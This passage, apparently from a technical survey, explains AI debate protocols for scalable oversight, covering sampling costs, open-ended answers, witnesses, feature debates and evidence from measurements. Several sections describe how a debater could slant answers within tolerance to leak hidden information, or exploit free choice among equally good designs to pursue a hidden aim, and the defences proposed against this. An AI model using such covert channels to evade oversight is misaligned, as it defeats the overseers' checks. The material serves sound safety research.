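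The constants in "on the order of K²" are large. In the published protocol, the judge samples a disputed step about 20 million × K² times and checks Alice's probability to within 1/(600K). Even when K = 1, that means 20 million samples, which may take seconds if the oracle is software but is more than any developer can collect from human raters. Better constants would reduce the number only partly, since measuring a share to within 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of answers by any method. A poll of 100 raters can miss the true share by nine points, so it would be enough only for programs whose answers stay correct despite errors of that size in every ruling.

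A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean, as Irving (2023) announced in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version counts oracle queries but not memory or other computing steps. It also improves the theorem slightly by applying the Lipschitz condition only to the question under debate. K can therefore be small for this question even if the program is sensitive on another, such as a near-tied vote.

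### Slanting answers within the tolerance

Even if Alice's small errors can't change the verdict, they can carry information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the question is not about the cause. She can defend the correct answer while slanting her evidence towards that explanation.

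In the model, Alice knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. With K = 1, she can shift each probability by up to about 1/2,400 and still win about as often as before. Someone who reads the whole run sees slightly too many or too few 1s, much as a very large poll reveals a very small lead. The information about the fact grows in proportion to Δ²T, so at this Δ, revealing the fact takes on the order of six million steps.

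As a defence, Holland and colleagues let Bob dispute Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel in the average, so a constant bias becomes visible. With a window of 10,000 steps, an Alice who shifts her probabilities by 1/15,000 or more wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with the right answer still wins at least three in five. Smaller shifts are still possible, but they need on the order of 225 million steps to reveal the fact. The judge must also sample every step in the window instead of just one.

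In the model, Alice can send a message only by nudging numbers, which is slow. A debater who writes in ordinary language can also choose which true things to mention and in what order, and the window test doesn't address that. Some information also leaks without any slant. In another example from Holland and colleagues, a program searches a list at random and stops at the first marked entry. If one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other, the program stops in that half three times out of four, so even an honest result reveals something about where the marked entries are.

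### What typically happens, and how likely it is

The question "Will it be wet on 1 June?" can be about what typically happens on such a day, the probability of rain, or one particular 1 June.

The theorem applies directly to questions about what usually happens in a simulation. If 80 percent of simulated June days are wet, Alice can successfully defend "usually wet". If the share is 50 percent, neither "usually wet" nor "usually dry" meets the two-thirds requirement, so the theorem doesn't determine who wins.

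With some extra work, debate can also settle questions about how likely an outcome is. Suppose the question is whether the chance of a flood this season is above 10 percent, and everyone knows that the chance is either at most 8 percent or at least 12 percent. A new program can simulate the season several hundred times and output "yes" if more than a tenth of the runs contain a flood. An error of two percentage points in the chance of a flood is then enough to reverse the answer. This can make K up to 50 times as large as for a single season, and the number of rulings up to 2,500 times as large. Narrowing the margin from two percentage points to one would quadruple the number of rulings again.

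A developer could also hold many debates about a single simulated season and count how often Alice wins. Holland and colleagues show that if both debaters estimate the probabilities carefully, Alice's probability of winning is within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's probability of outputting "yes".

Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle even exact probabilities, using the method for counting primes. The probability of an outcome is the share of all possible noise sequences that lead to it, and the debaters can split those sequences by the first coin flip. Suppose Alice claims that ten coin flips will all land heads with probability one half. She has to give the probability after a first head and after a first tail, and the two must average one half. She says 1 and 0, and Bob challenges the 1. Two probabilities can average 1 only if both are 1, so Alice must claim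 that ten heads is still certain after a head and then a tail, which the judge can see is impossible.

A realistic Bob can't always compute such probabilities exactly. He can estimate them by sampling, but if Alice hides a small error in one of a huge number of noise sequences, his samples will almost certainly miss it.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. These probabilities describe the debaters' uncertainty about fixed answers, such as whether a number has a factor in some range, rather than chance. Both this protocol and the sampling protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same query, so neither replaces the 2023 theorem when the same query can get different rulings.

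Irving and colleagues had suggested a simpler rule for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Each debater states how confident they are in each point, and the opponent may attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Without this rule, Bob could defeat a good cumulative argument by showing that one piece of evidence alone proves little. Someone still has to combine the pieces. Irving and colleagues say debate handles this perfectly when the combination is something like addition, but they aren't sure about other cases. They also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

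### Averages over large data sets

The natural debate is fairly long even for a simple average. Suppose Alice states the average of 2^20 payments, or about a million. If the debaters repeatedly halve the list, as in the count of primes, they take 20 rounds to reach a single payment that the judge can look up. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the size of the data set.

Irving and colleagues were also concerned about how the debaters would describe the subsets. "Rows 262,145 to 524,288" is precise, but a person can't use it to judge whether the stated average is reasonable. "Payments to suppliers in March" is easier to think about, but the debaters would have to show that such groups cover every payment exactly once. They would also need to compute the average of any group that comes up.

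The gate-by-gate protocol removes the long exchange. Alice writes down a running total after every payment, Bob names one that doesn't follow from the total before it, and a person checks that one addition. There is still a logarithmic term, the length of the error's address, which is about 20 bits for a million payments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' lower bound on lookups means that no other protocol can avoid this term for an exact average.

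If a rough figure will do, the judge may not need debaters. A random sample of about 10,000 payments is enough to estimate the share of late payments to within one percentage point, however many payments there are in total. Sampling works badly when a few entries dominate the average. If one payment was for a billion dollars and the other million or so were for $1,000 each, the average is about $2,000, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including the large payment. In a debate, if Alice claims that the average is $1,000, Bob can refute her by pointing to the large payment.

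### What will happen on one occasion

None of these protocols can settle what the weather will be on a particular 1 June. The judge can repeat a simulated step or ask more raters, but can't sample a day that hasn't happened yet. A debate may establish that a simulation gives an 80 percent chance of rain, and that answer remains correct even if the day turns out dry. It doesn't establish whether the simulation resembles the real atmosphere.

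A developer could wait for the outcome and score the debaters' forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses to evaluate language models. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The paper notes that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence.

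Picking a winner from a single event can reward the less accurate debater. Suppose the real probability is 0.6, Alice says 0.95 and Bob says 0.55. If the event happens, Alice wins because her squared error is 0.0025 and Bob's is 0.2025.

 The four possible scores and their averages are:

| | Alice says 0.95 | Bob says 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (60 percent) | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |
| It doesn't happen (40 percent) | 0.9025 | 0.3025 |
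| Average | 0.3625 | 0.2425 |

Alice has the better score 60 percent of the time, although her forecast is much worse than Bob's. If the debaters' rewards depend on the size of the difference between their scores, and not just on whose score is better, Bob gets the higher reward on average.

Debaters may also lack the knowledge needed for a good forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared forecasts on 4,974 questions. The best language model working alone had a Brier score of 0.095, where lower is better, and a calibrated outside forecast scored 0.076. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073, so the models did contribute something.

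Some evidence suggests that debate improves people's probability estimates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges stated their confidence before and after hearing AI systems argue. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side. Always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25, so the judges were slightly worse than that baseline before debate and slightly better after it. The experimenters could score these claims immediately because they already knew the answers, but nobody knows the answer to a forecast when it is made.

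## Can debate choose among designs, plans and other open-ended answers?

The theorems about debate concern yes-or-no questions, but people also want AI systems to design products, plan projects and recommend holidays. In principle, a plan can be determined by asking one yes-or-no question per bit, but a plan of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions. It is simpler for Alice to write the whole plan and for the debaters to argue about the single question of whether it is acceptable. Either way, somebody has to decide what "acceptable" means. The judge may want the best plan or just one that works, and may not be able to say in advance what makes a plan good.

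### The best holiday in two statements

In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, two statements are enough to find the best destination if the judge can compare any two destinations, for example by ranking Hawaii above Bali and Bali above Alaska.

| Alice says | Better answers open to Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Bali, Hawaii | Bob |
| Bali | Hawaii | Bob |
| Hawaii | none | Alice |

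Alice can win only by naming Hawaii. Bob doesn't have to know the best destination, as long as he can think of a better one than Alice's.

The judge's first impression may be wrong, as when Bali looks better than Alaska until Alice mentions the traveller's passport. The debaters then debate the comparison itself until one of them resigns. Irving and colleagues don't end the debate when the judge feels sure, because the judge may feel sure after every statement and change sides after the next. If Alice responds to "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she loses even though Hawaii is the right answer, which gives her a reason to start with Hawaii next time.

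### Preferences that form a cycle

This method fails if every option loses to some other option. This can happen when the judge compares destinations on scenery, weather and the journey, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |
| Weather | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| Journey | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |

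The judge now prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska. Whatever Alice names, Bob can name a place the judge prefers, so he always wins and Alice has no reason to choose one answer over another.

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies for debates in which the order of speaking gives one side an advantage. One is to have the debaters speak at the same time, which turns this example into rock-paper-scissors, where each debater's best strategy is to name each destination a third of the time. This excludes a fourth destination that the judge likes less than the other three, but it doesn't choose among those three. Another is to hold the debate twice with the roles reversed, but that doesn't choose either, since each debater wins once.

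The third remedy is to give the disadvantaged debater extra points, as Go players do, so the judge must give scores instead of just naming a winner. Scores let the debate choose an answer even when every option loses to another. If Alaska beats Bali by one point, Bali beats Hawaii by two and Hawaii beats Alaska by three, Alice should name Bali, because its worst defeat is the smallest. Voting theorists call this the minimax rule. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to get such scores from people.

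A developer can look for cycles by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every statement reverses that opinion, including the last, the debate isn't settling anything. But the reversals may also come from a bias towards the last speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had debaters speak simultaneously because there were signs of this bias in an earlier experiment.

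### Defending "I don't know"

Sometimes the judge can't compare two options. If neither Alaska nor Bali seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, the result depends on which debater has the burden of proof. If Bob must name a better destination, Alice wins with either answer, and the debate shows only that no option is better than her choice. If Alice must show that her choice is at least as good as every other, she loses with either answer, and the correct answer is that no destination is best.

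Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward Alice for admitting ignorance, but only if she can defend that answer. She might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Suppose he says that Bali is warmer and Alice replies that Alaska has glaciers. If the judge can't weigh warmth against glaciers, Alice has defended her answer. Bob can defeat it by showing that the traveller couldn't reach the glaciers in February.

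Alice can also claim that a question would take too long to resolve, as in the earlier debate limited to 100 moves. She has to show this by playing against Bob, because almost any argument could go on for a very long time if both sides let it. Professional games of Go, for example, very rarely last more than 400 moves, but people have constructed legal games of more than 10^47 moves.

If the judge accepts claims of ignorance too easily, the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless. A developer would notice this, but would find it harder to detect the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob can't convince the judge of that.

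A protocol can also leave a question unanswered. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer could argue that a research system trained by debate is safe. Their protocol gives no answer when a question has no stable argument. They regard this as safe, but point out that the protocol would not be very useful if it happened often.

### Is it good enough, or is it the best?

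Suppose a theatre needs an evacuation plan, and a simple program can calculate T(w, s), the number of minutes plan w takes to clear the building if a fire starts at place s. The manager might ask for a plan that takes at most four minutes wherever the fire starts, or for the plan with the shortest worst-case time.

| Question | Alice can win when |
|---|---|
| Is there a plan that is good enough? | ∃w∀s. T(w, s) ≤ 4 |
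| Is there a plan at least as good as every other? | ∃w∀w′∃s′∀s. T(w, s) ≤ T(w′, s′) |

The first formula describes a debate of two statements, in which Alice gives a plan and Bob names a fire that defeats it. The second describes a debate of four statements, in which Alice gives her plan w, Bob gives a rival plan w′, Alice names a fire s′ that the rival handles badly, and Bob has to name a fire s that her plan handles even worse.

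| | Fire on the stage | Fire in the foyer | Fire in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's plan | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Bob's rival | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

Bob's plan is faster in two of the three cases, but Alice points to a fire in the foyer, for which his plan takes five minutes. Bob can't find a fire for which her plan takes more than five minutes, so she wins.

The second question is much harder for a realistic Bob. To show that a plan isn't good enough, he needs to find one dangerous fire. To show that it isn't the best, he needs to invent a better plan, which may be as hard as the original task. If he fails, the judge learns only that Alice's plan is at least as good as any that Bob could think of. A developer could instead keep asking for a good-enough plan with a stricter limit each time, such as four minutes and then three and a half. Every success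 produces a usable plan, though a failure may just mean that Alice couldn't find a plan that met the limit.

### A plan as a witness

The evacuation program gives exact times, but most plans depend on human judgment. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend doubly-efficient debate to answers that Alice proposes herself. Everyone has a program M that checks proposed solutions using human rulings.

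1. Alice writes down a witness w, which contains her plan and an argument that it will work.
2. The debaters hold the usual doubly-efficient debate about whether M accepts w.

The judge needs no more rulings than in a debate without a witness. That number is fixed if people always give the same answer to the same question, and is on the order of K² if their answers are random, where K is again the program's sensitivity to small errors in the rulings' probabilities.

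In the earlier caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan for reviewing the studies. With a witness, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a way to find out and justifies each step. M's instructions are to check that every step and its justification are clearly correct, then carry out the plan. Bob may object to a bad step in the plan, such as counting studies that lasted only a day, or to a mistake in carrying it out.

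The theorem assumes that someone gives the honest Alice a good witness, which here is a good plan, and it limits only the work she does after that. If she can't find a good plan, she can't win, even if one exists.

The verdict also depends on Alice's argument, so a good plan with a poor justification loses. If people would approve every step of the argument for a plan, the plan wins even if it would fail, and they may have to try it to discover the failure.

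Random rulings are also a problem when every step has to pass. Suppose a plan has 50 sound steps and each rater approves a sound step with probability 97 percent. If M asks one rater about each step, the plan passes only 22 percent of the time, but the theorem requires two thirds. If M asks 101 raters about each step and takes the majority, the plan passes almost every time and K is below 3. The extra raters take little human time, because the debaters predict nearly all of their answers. But if raters are evenly divided about some step, asking more of them won't help.

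### Answers too long to show the judge

Some answers are too long for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing has worked. Each debater commits to a full answer at the start, then shows the judge short passages from either answer. Irving and colleagues suggest this also offers some protection from a harmful answer, because the other debater can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden.

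The debaters must not be able to misquote the documents. Irving and colleagues compare a debate where misquoting is possible to an argument about a coin that nobody uncovers. Software can prevent misquoting by storing both documents and displaying the quoted passages itself.

This works well for errors that fit in one passage. If Bob says the summary gets a date wrong, he quotes the sentence. Omissions are not much harder to check. If Bob says the summary never mentions the effect on house prices, Alice can refute him by showing the page that does. Showing that 100 pages are subtly one-sided is more difficult, since every passage may be fair by itself. The debaters would have to break that claim into parts, for example by comparing how much space the summary gives to the evidence on each side.

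If the answer is a series of actions, such as a robot's movements, later actions may depend on the results of earlier ones. In that case, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The witness theorem requires someone to write a program M that checks the plan. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the example of an AI system that carries out a social science research project. The instructions might name the question and the data, but they won't list everything a careful researcher knows not to do. If the system tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5 percent threshold, it will find about ten "significant" effects even if none exist, and it could write a paper about the most surprising one.

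*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with this by turning the finished paper into yes-or-no claims, for example that a certain statistical assumption is justified. That covers the claims the paper makes. To cover unwritten rules as well, M could ask whether the project violates any requirement that the judge would accept as reasonable. Bob would point out the 200 subgroups, and the judge would only have to recognise the problem. Alice would need the right to dispute the requirement, because a judge who accepted every sensible-sounding rule would reject every project.

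Irving and colleagues are less sure about criteria that people can't explain even when asked. People constantly reason with concepts they can't formalise, and the theorems may not carry over to debates about those concepts.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn the judge's criterion, knowing only a set of criteria the judge might be using. In each round, the debaters see a new question, Alice proposes yes or no, and the two argue. They then learn what the judge concluded from the argument, but they never find out whether Alice's answer was correct. Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers she gives over time.

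They found cases where debaters who cooperate learn the criterion after a constant number of mistakes, whereas debaters who try to beat each other never do. This seems plausible, because an argument that reveals what the judge cares about may not help either debater win. They also found that the judge's errors can multiply. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k misjudged rounds lead to at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k corrupted rounds add only slightly more than k mistakes. The model also assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which excludes both the cycle of holidays and the incomparable pair.

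Questions about values are the hardest case. Two judges who weigh freedom and safety differently can hear the same debate and reach opposite verdicts, each correct for that judge in the oracle model. The theorems don't determine whose judgment the oracle should represent. Irving and colleagues ask whether an argument can move people away from a mistaken moral intuition. They propose testing this on questions where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from their safety argument.

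### Choices that the debate does not test

Even when everyone agrees on the criterion, many designs may satisfy it. If 1,024 versions of a program are equally good, Alice can pick any of them and win, and her choice can carry ten bits of hidden information. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) worry that a misaligned system could use this freedom to pursue an aim of its own. It might always choose designs that are slightly easier to attack later, or give sound research advice but never mention certain things the researchers have overlooked.

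This is a gap in the kind of argument Buhl and colleagues outline. They assume a setting where a few mistakes do little damage, and argue that debate training could keep the share of mistakes small. But a design that passes the debate doesn't count as a mistake, so a small share of mistakes doesn't rule out a long series of passing designs that all serve a hidden purpose.

Debate can reduce the problem when the judge would recognise the harm. One commenter on the post points out that advice which mentions an overlooked flaw is better than advice which doesn't, so the honest version should win a comparison between the two. Asking for the best design instead of a good-enough one has the same effect, because Alice can then choose only among ties. One of the post's authors replies that this doesn't always work, since the harm may be too hard to explain to a person, or may come from many small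 choices that no single debate brings together.

Pfau and Irving propose to make Alice choose at random, using a second game.

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil". The rule can be arbitrary.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins provided that he can produce an output of similar quality that the rule allows.

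Suppose eight designs are equally good by every visible measure, but four of them contain a hidden weakness. Bob's best rule is to allow just one design, picked at random, so Alice wins one game in eight. If she submits only the four weak designs, Bob can always allow a sound one, and she never wins. Her best strategy is to submit all eight equally often, so she cannot favour the weak ones.

But half of her designs are still weak. Pfau and Irving set "at most half" as a first goal, and reach it by assuming that every bad output has a good one near it that looks about as good. The commenter objects that the game would corrupt even an honest Alice, and it does in the example. If she submits only the four sound designs, Bob can always allow a weak one, and she has to start submitting weak designs to win at all.

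The author replies that bad outputs should be rare among those that look good. If only ten of 1,000 passing designs are weak, choosing one at random produces a weak design 1 percent of the time. The remaining weaknesses would also be less likely to serve the same hidden aim. The author doubts that the game could give the stronger guarantee needed when a single hidden weakness would be catastrophic.

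The analysis also assumes unlimited computing power. A realistic Alice might vary only trivial details, such as variable names. Pfau and Irving therefore suggest that Bob express his rule as a short prompt, which can describe meaningful features of a design but not an arbitrary renaming. This restriction works only if short prompts can distinguish every harmful kind of design from the rest. Bob might also share Alice's hidden aim and help her.

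The commenter would prefer to keep Alice's output close to what a human would write at each point. The author replies that this needs a continuing supply of human work and would hold back a system more capable than people. The author would be fairly confident in the game if a model were trained to write code with security holes and playing the game then brought the rate of holes back to normal.

### Open debate

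In many experiments, the experimenter assigns each debater a side, so a model sometimes has to defend an answer it would not have given. This setup poorly represents a system that proposes its own plan. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, both debaters choose their own answers, so neither is forced to lie.

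Researchers call a format "open debate" if a debater can choose what to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2024 version in which one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. In the paper's own version, Alice writes a solution to a coding or logic problem and Bob decides whether to agree, so both can win or both can lose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to play both roles on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

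The two reward schemes have different weaknesses. Under the one used by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's reward falls whenever the judge believes Alice, so he has a reason to attack correct solutions too. One of their prompts told him to confirm correct work, but his reward was still higher when the judge doubted Alice. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, Bob can agree with Alice and share the win, which removes his reason to attack correct solutions but means the game is no longer zero-sum. Irving and colleagues had warned against rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would happen.

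Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks that most need a method like debate. So far, though, both groups have tested problems whose answers software can check. In both formats, the judge decides only whether Alice's answer is correct. That is enough for a mathematics problem, but a debate over whether a plan is the best one would also have to let Bob win by proposing a better plan.

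## Can debate settle questions that depend on facts about the world?

A debate can't settle how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin, as Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018. Even if both debaters watched it fall, Alice can say "heads" and Bob "tails" in every round, and breaking either claim into parts doesn't help, because no part is easier to check than the whole. If the judge can look at the coin, the dispute ends in one step. So a debate about the world must give the judge some access to facts that the debaters can't tamper with.

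### Evidence that nobody can fake

One way for debate to settle a question about the world is to include the evidence in the question. Irving and colleagues imagine asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. No judge can study the whole picture, so each debater shows the judge small regions of it. The debaters may choose misleading regions but cannot alter the picture.

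"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the judge saw only a few pixels. One program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. In one version, the liar had to name a digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge is right with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit | Honest side wins, liar names nothing |
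|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The lying program could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest program could not show the judge the empty gap that an 8 would have filled. A debate can therefore reach the wrong answer when its rules exclude the evidence that would refute a lie, even if all the evidence shown is genuine.

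In a version for people, the debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice says that a certain point is green because it is the cat's eye, Bob can reveal that pixel and win if it isn't green. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she is right about the colour. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

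Later experiments differ in how much outside information they allow. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has beaten advice from a single AI system in tests where the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, because the debaters bring out evidence from it. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the debaters received reference sources and had to cite them. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, the judge's instructions rule out searches, calculators and running code, and require the judge to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, since a debater might invent one. That is reasonable in mathematics, but a similar rule would make most factual debates impossible, because debaters cannot prove facts such as last year's rainfall.

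### Measurements as oracle answers

The oracle in the theorems can also be a measuring instrument. Suppose a food company asks whether a cold store stayed below −18 °C all year, and a sensor recorded the temperature every minute, giving 525,600 readings. If Alice says yes and Bob knows of a warm spell, he names one minute from it and the judge looks up that reading. Doubly-efficient debate works as well with these readings as with human rulings.

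The correct answer is then whatever follows from the readings. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, an honest Alice will win with a false claim about the store. Bob can object to the sensor only if the agreed program includes a check on it, such as a comparison with a second thermometer. That check works only if the second thermometer is accurate.

The theorems also assume the debaters can query the oracle themselves. This is easy with a stored log, but not with a measurement that nobody has taken yet. Without the measurement, the debaters have to predict its result, and Bob may fail to challenge a false claim because he predicts wrongly.

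### Feature debates

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a model in which the debaters argue only by revealing facts. They call its simplest form a "feature debate".

- The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all of them.
- A question asks for the value of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes.
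- Each debater gives an answer. Its error is its distance from the true value.
- A statement reveals one feature. In a debate of N rounds, each debater makes N statements.
- The judge knows how likely every possible world is, and works out the expected value of f from the features revealed.
- The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins by the difference.

If Alice says 0.8, Bob says 0.4 and the final estimate is 0.7, then Alice misses by 0.1 and Bob by 0.3, so Alice gains 0.2 and Bob loses 0.2. The judge can check one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey assume this deters lies about features, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would test it. Debaters in the model can therefore deceive the judge only by choosing which true things to reveal.

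If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds always leads to the truth, since either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the debate can end in the largest possible error. Suppose the question is whether four gauges all read exactly 1, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. They do, but the judge starts out thinking every reading from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In four rounds, the honest debater shows all four gauges and wins. If there are only three rounds and the opponent talks about something else, one gauge stays hidden. The judge considers it practically impossible that this gauge reads exactly 1, and so settles on 0.

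Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair because one side must produce four facts and the other none. They also use a question about whether a number is odd or even to show that the average error can be one half. For the 1,000-clause contract, if each clause is as likely to be defective as not, the judge's estimate stays at one half until the debaters have revealed every clause. In a 999-round debate, a debater who answers "one half" can win by never mentioning a clause, because the opponent can't reveal all 1,000 alone, even though the true value is 0 or 1.

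In the gate-by-gate protocol, the judge needed only one or two rulings for the same contract, because Bob could point to where Alice's running tally went wrong. Debaters in a feature debate can't make claims about totals or patterns, so they can't catch each other in a contradiction. Kovařík and Carey consider this an important limitation of their model. In their example of a debate that allows such claims, one debater says a brown patch is a dog's ear, the other says it is the collar of a white cat, and they continue until one of them makes a claim about a single pixel.

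### Swings and stalling

An odd-or-even question can also make the judge confidently wrong repeatedly. Suppose each of ten welds has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the question is whether the number of faulty welds is odd, and all ten are faulty. The judge starts by giving "odd" a probability of 9 percent, raises it to 92 percent after learning of the first faulty weld, and lowers it to 7 percent after the second, because each time the judge thinks the remaining welds are probably sound.

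A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where an unlikely problem would make the answer "no" unless an equally unlikely fix is present. If Bob reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero until Alice reveals the fix. Some problems take several statements to answer. If Alice has ten statements and needs four to make her case and three to answer each problem Bob raises, she can answer two problems and still make her case, but not three.

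Swapping the debaters' speaking order reveals some of these failures. If the judge ends at 0.3 when one side speaks last and at 0.7 when the other does, every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally good play, and whatever the truth is, some of those answers are off by at least 0.2. But a debate can pass this test and still fail, as in the contract example, where the judge ends at 0.5 in either order.

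Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose investigators ask whether a fire started in the kitchen, and the odds start even. Four facts point to the kitchen and multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2 and 2. Two facts point elsewhere and divide the odds by 4 and 2. Each debater reveals the facts for their side from strongest to weakest, then mentions something irrelevant once they run out.

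| Rounds | Odds that it was the kitchen | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The order of speaking no longer matters, and there is a single best answer for both debaters. After two rounds, the judge is only 14 percentage points from the estimate that all the evidence supports. The judge can also tell how much might still be missing, because no later fact from either side will be stronger than the last one that side revealed. All this requires the judge to know how much each fact should count and whether the facts are independent.

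### A dispute that ends in a load test

In engineering, a long argument may depend on one measurement. Suppose a town is considering a timber footbridge with a new kind of bolted joint. The town's building standard requires every joint to carry one and a half times the largest force that will act on it. Alice says the design meets the standard.

1. She splits this into three claims. No joint will meet a force above 200 kilonewtons, every joint can carry 300, and all other parts meet the standard. Bob challenges the claim about 300.
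2. She says that at 300 kilonewtons the steel plates hold, the bolts hold and the timber around the bolts doesn't split. Bob challenges the claim about the timber.
3. She cites tests on thinner timber, and Bob replies that thick timber behaves differently. Neither can break the question down any further.
4. The judge has a laboratory build one joint and pull on it with 300 kilonewtons.

If the joint holds, Alice wins. The judge has not checked the plates, the bolts or the calculation of the forces. He accepts them only because Bob could have challenged them and challenged the timber instead. If Bob overlooked a mistake in the forces, the bridge may be unsafe even though the joint held.

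If the timber splits at 240 kilonewtons, Bob wins, and the design fails the standard. The test doesn't show that the bridge would collapse, since 240 is more than the 200-kilonewton load that Alice expects. The debate answers whether the design meets the standard, which is a different question from whether the bridge would stand.

Alice could also use one word in two senses. Her 200 kilonewtons might describe the force of a crowd standing still, while the standard refers to a crowd walking in step. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater may define a term differently in different subclaims, and that a judge who rules only on the final subclaim may not notice. Cross-examination helps because Bob can ask copies of Alice what she means by "force" in each place, but prover-estimator debate has no such safeguard.

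Testing one joint also gives weak evidence about all joints of its kind. If 5 percent of them would split below 300 kilonewtons, a joint picked at random passes 95 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than 5 percent are bad, the laboratory has to test 59 joints and have none split below that load. As with random human rulings, Alice then has to defend a probability, and the judge needs many samples to check it.

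The theorems count one oracle query as one step, but a load test might take three weeks. In one earlier example, the sampling protocol for stable arguments needed 293 debates. If each debate ended in a different three-week test and the laboratory could run only one at a time, the tests would take about 17 years. If Bob can predict the results, the judge needs to run only a test that Bob expects to win. If Alice can predict them too, she may concede without the test.

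### When nobody can run the test

If the test would take too long, Alice can say that nobody knows whether the design meets the standard. Under Irving and colleagues' rule for admitting ignorance, she has to defend this answer, and Bob can defeat it by finding evidence that settles the question, such as a published test of the same joint. If he finds none, the debate has shown what evidence is missing. The town still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and most building rules already forbid building until someone has shown that the design is sound.

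The debaters could also argue about the probability that the joint would hold. The answer is then correct relative to the evidence so far, but a later test may still produce the outcome judged less likely.

Some tests do harm. For example, loading a finished bridge until it breaks would answer the question but destroy the bridge. Kovařík and Carey mention extending their model to dangerous experiments, in which a test may directly determine the debaters' rewards and the size of the error instead of giving the judge information. They don't develop this extension, but it shows that a judge should sometimes refuse a test that would settle the dispute.

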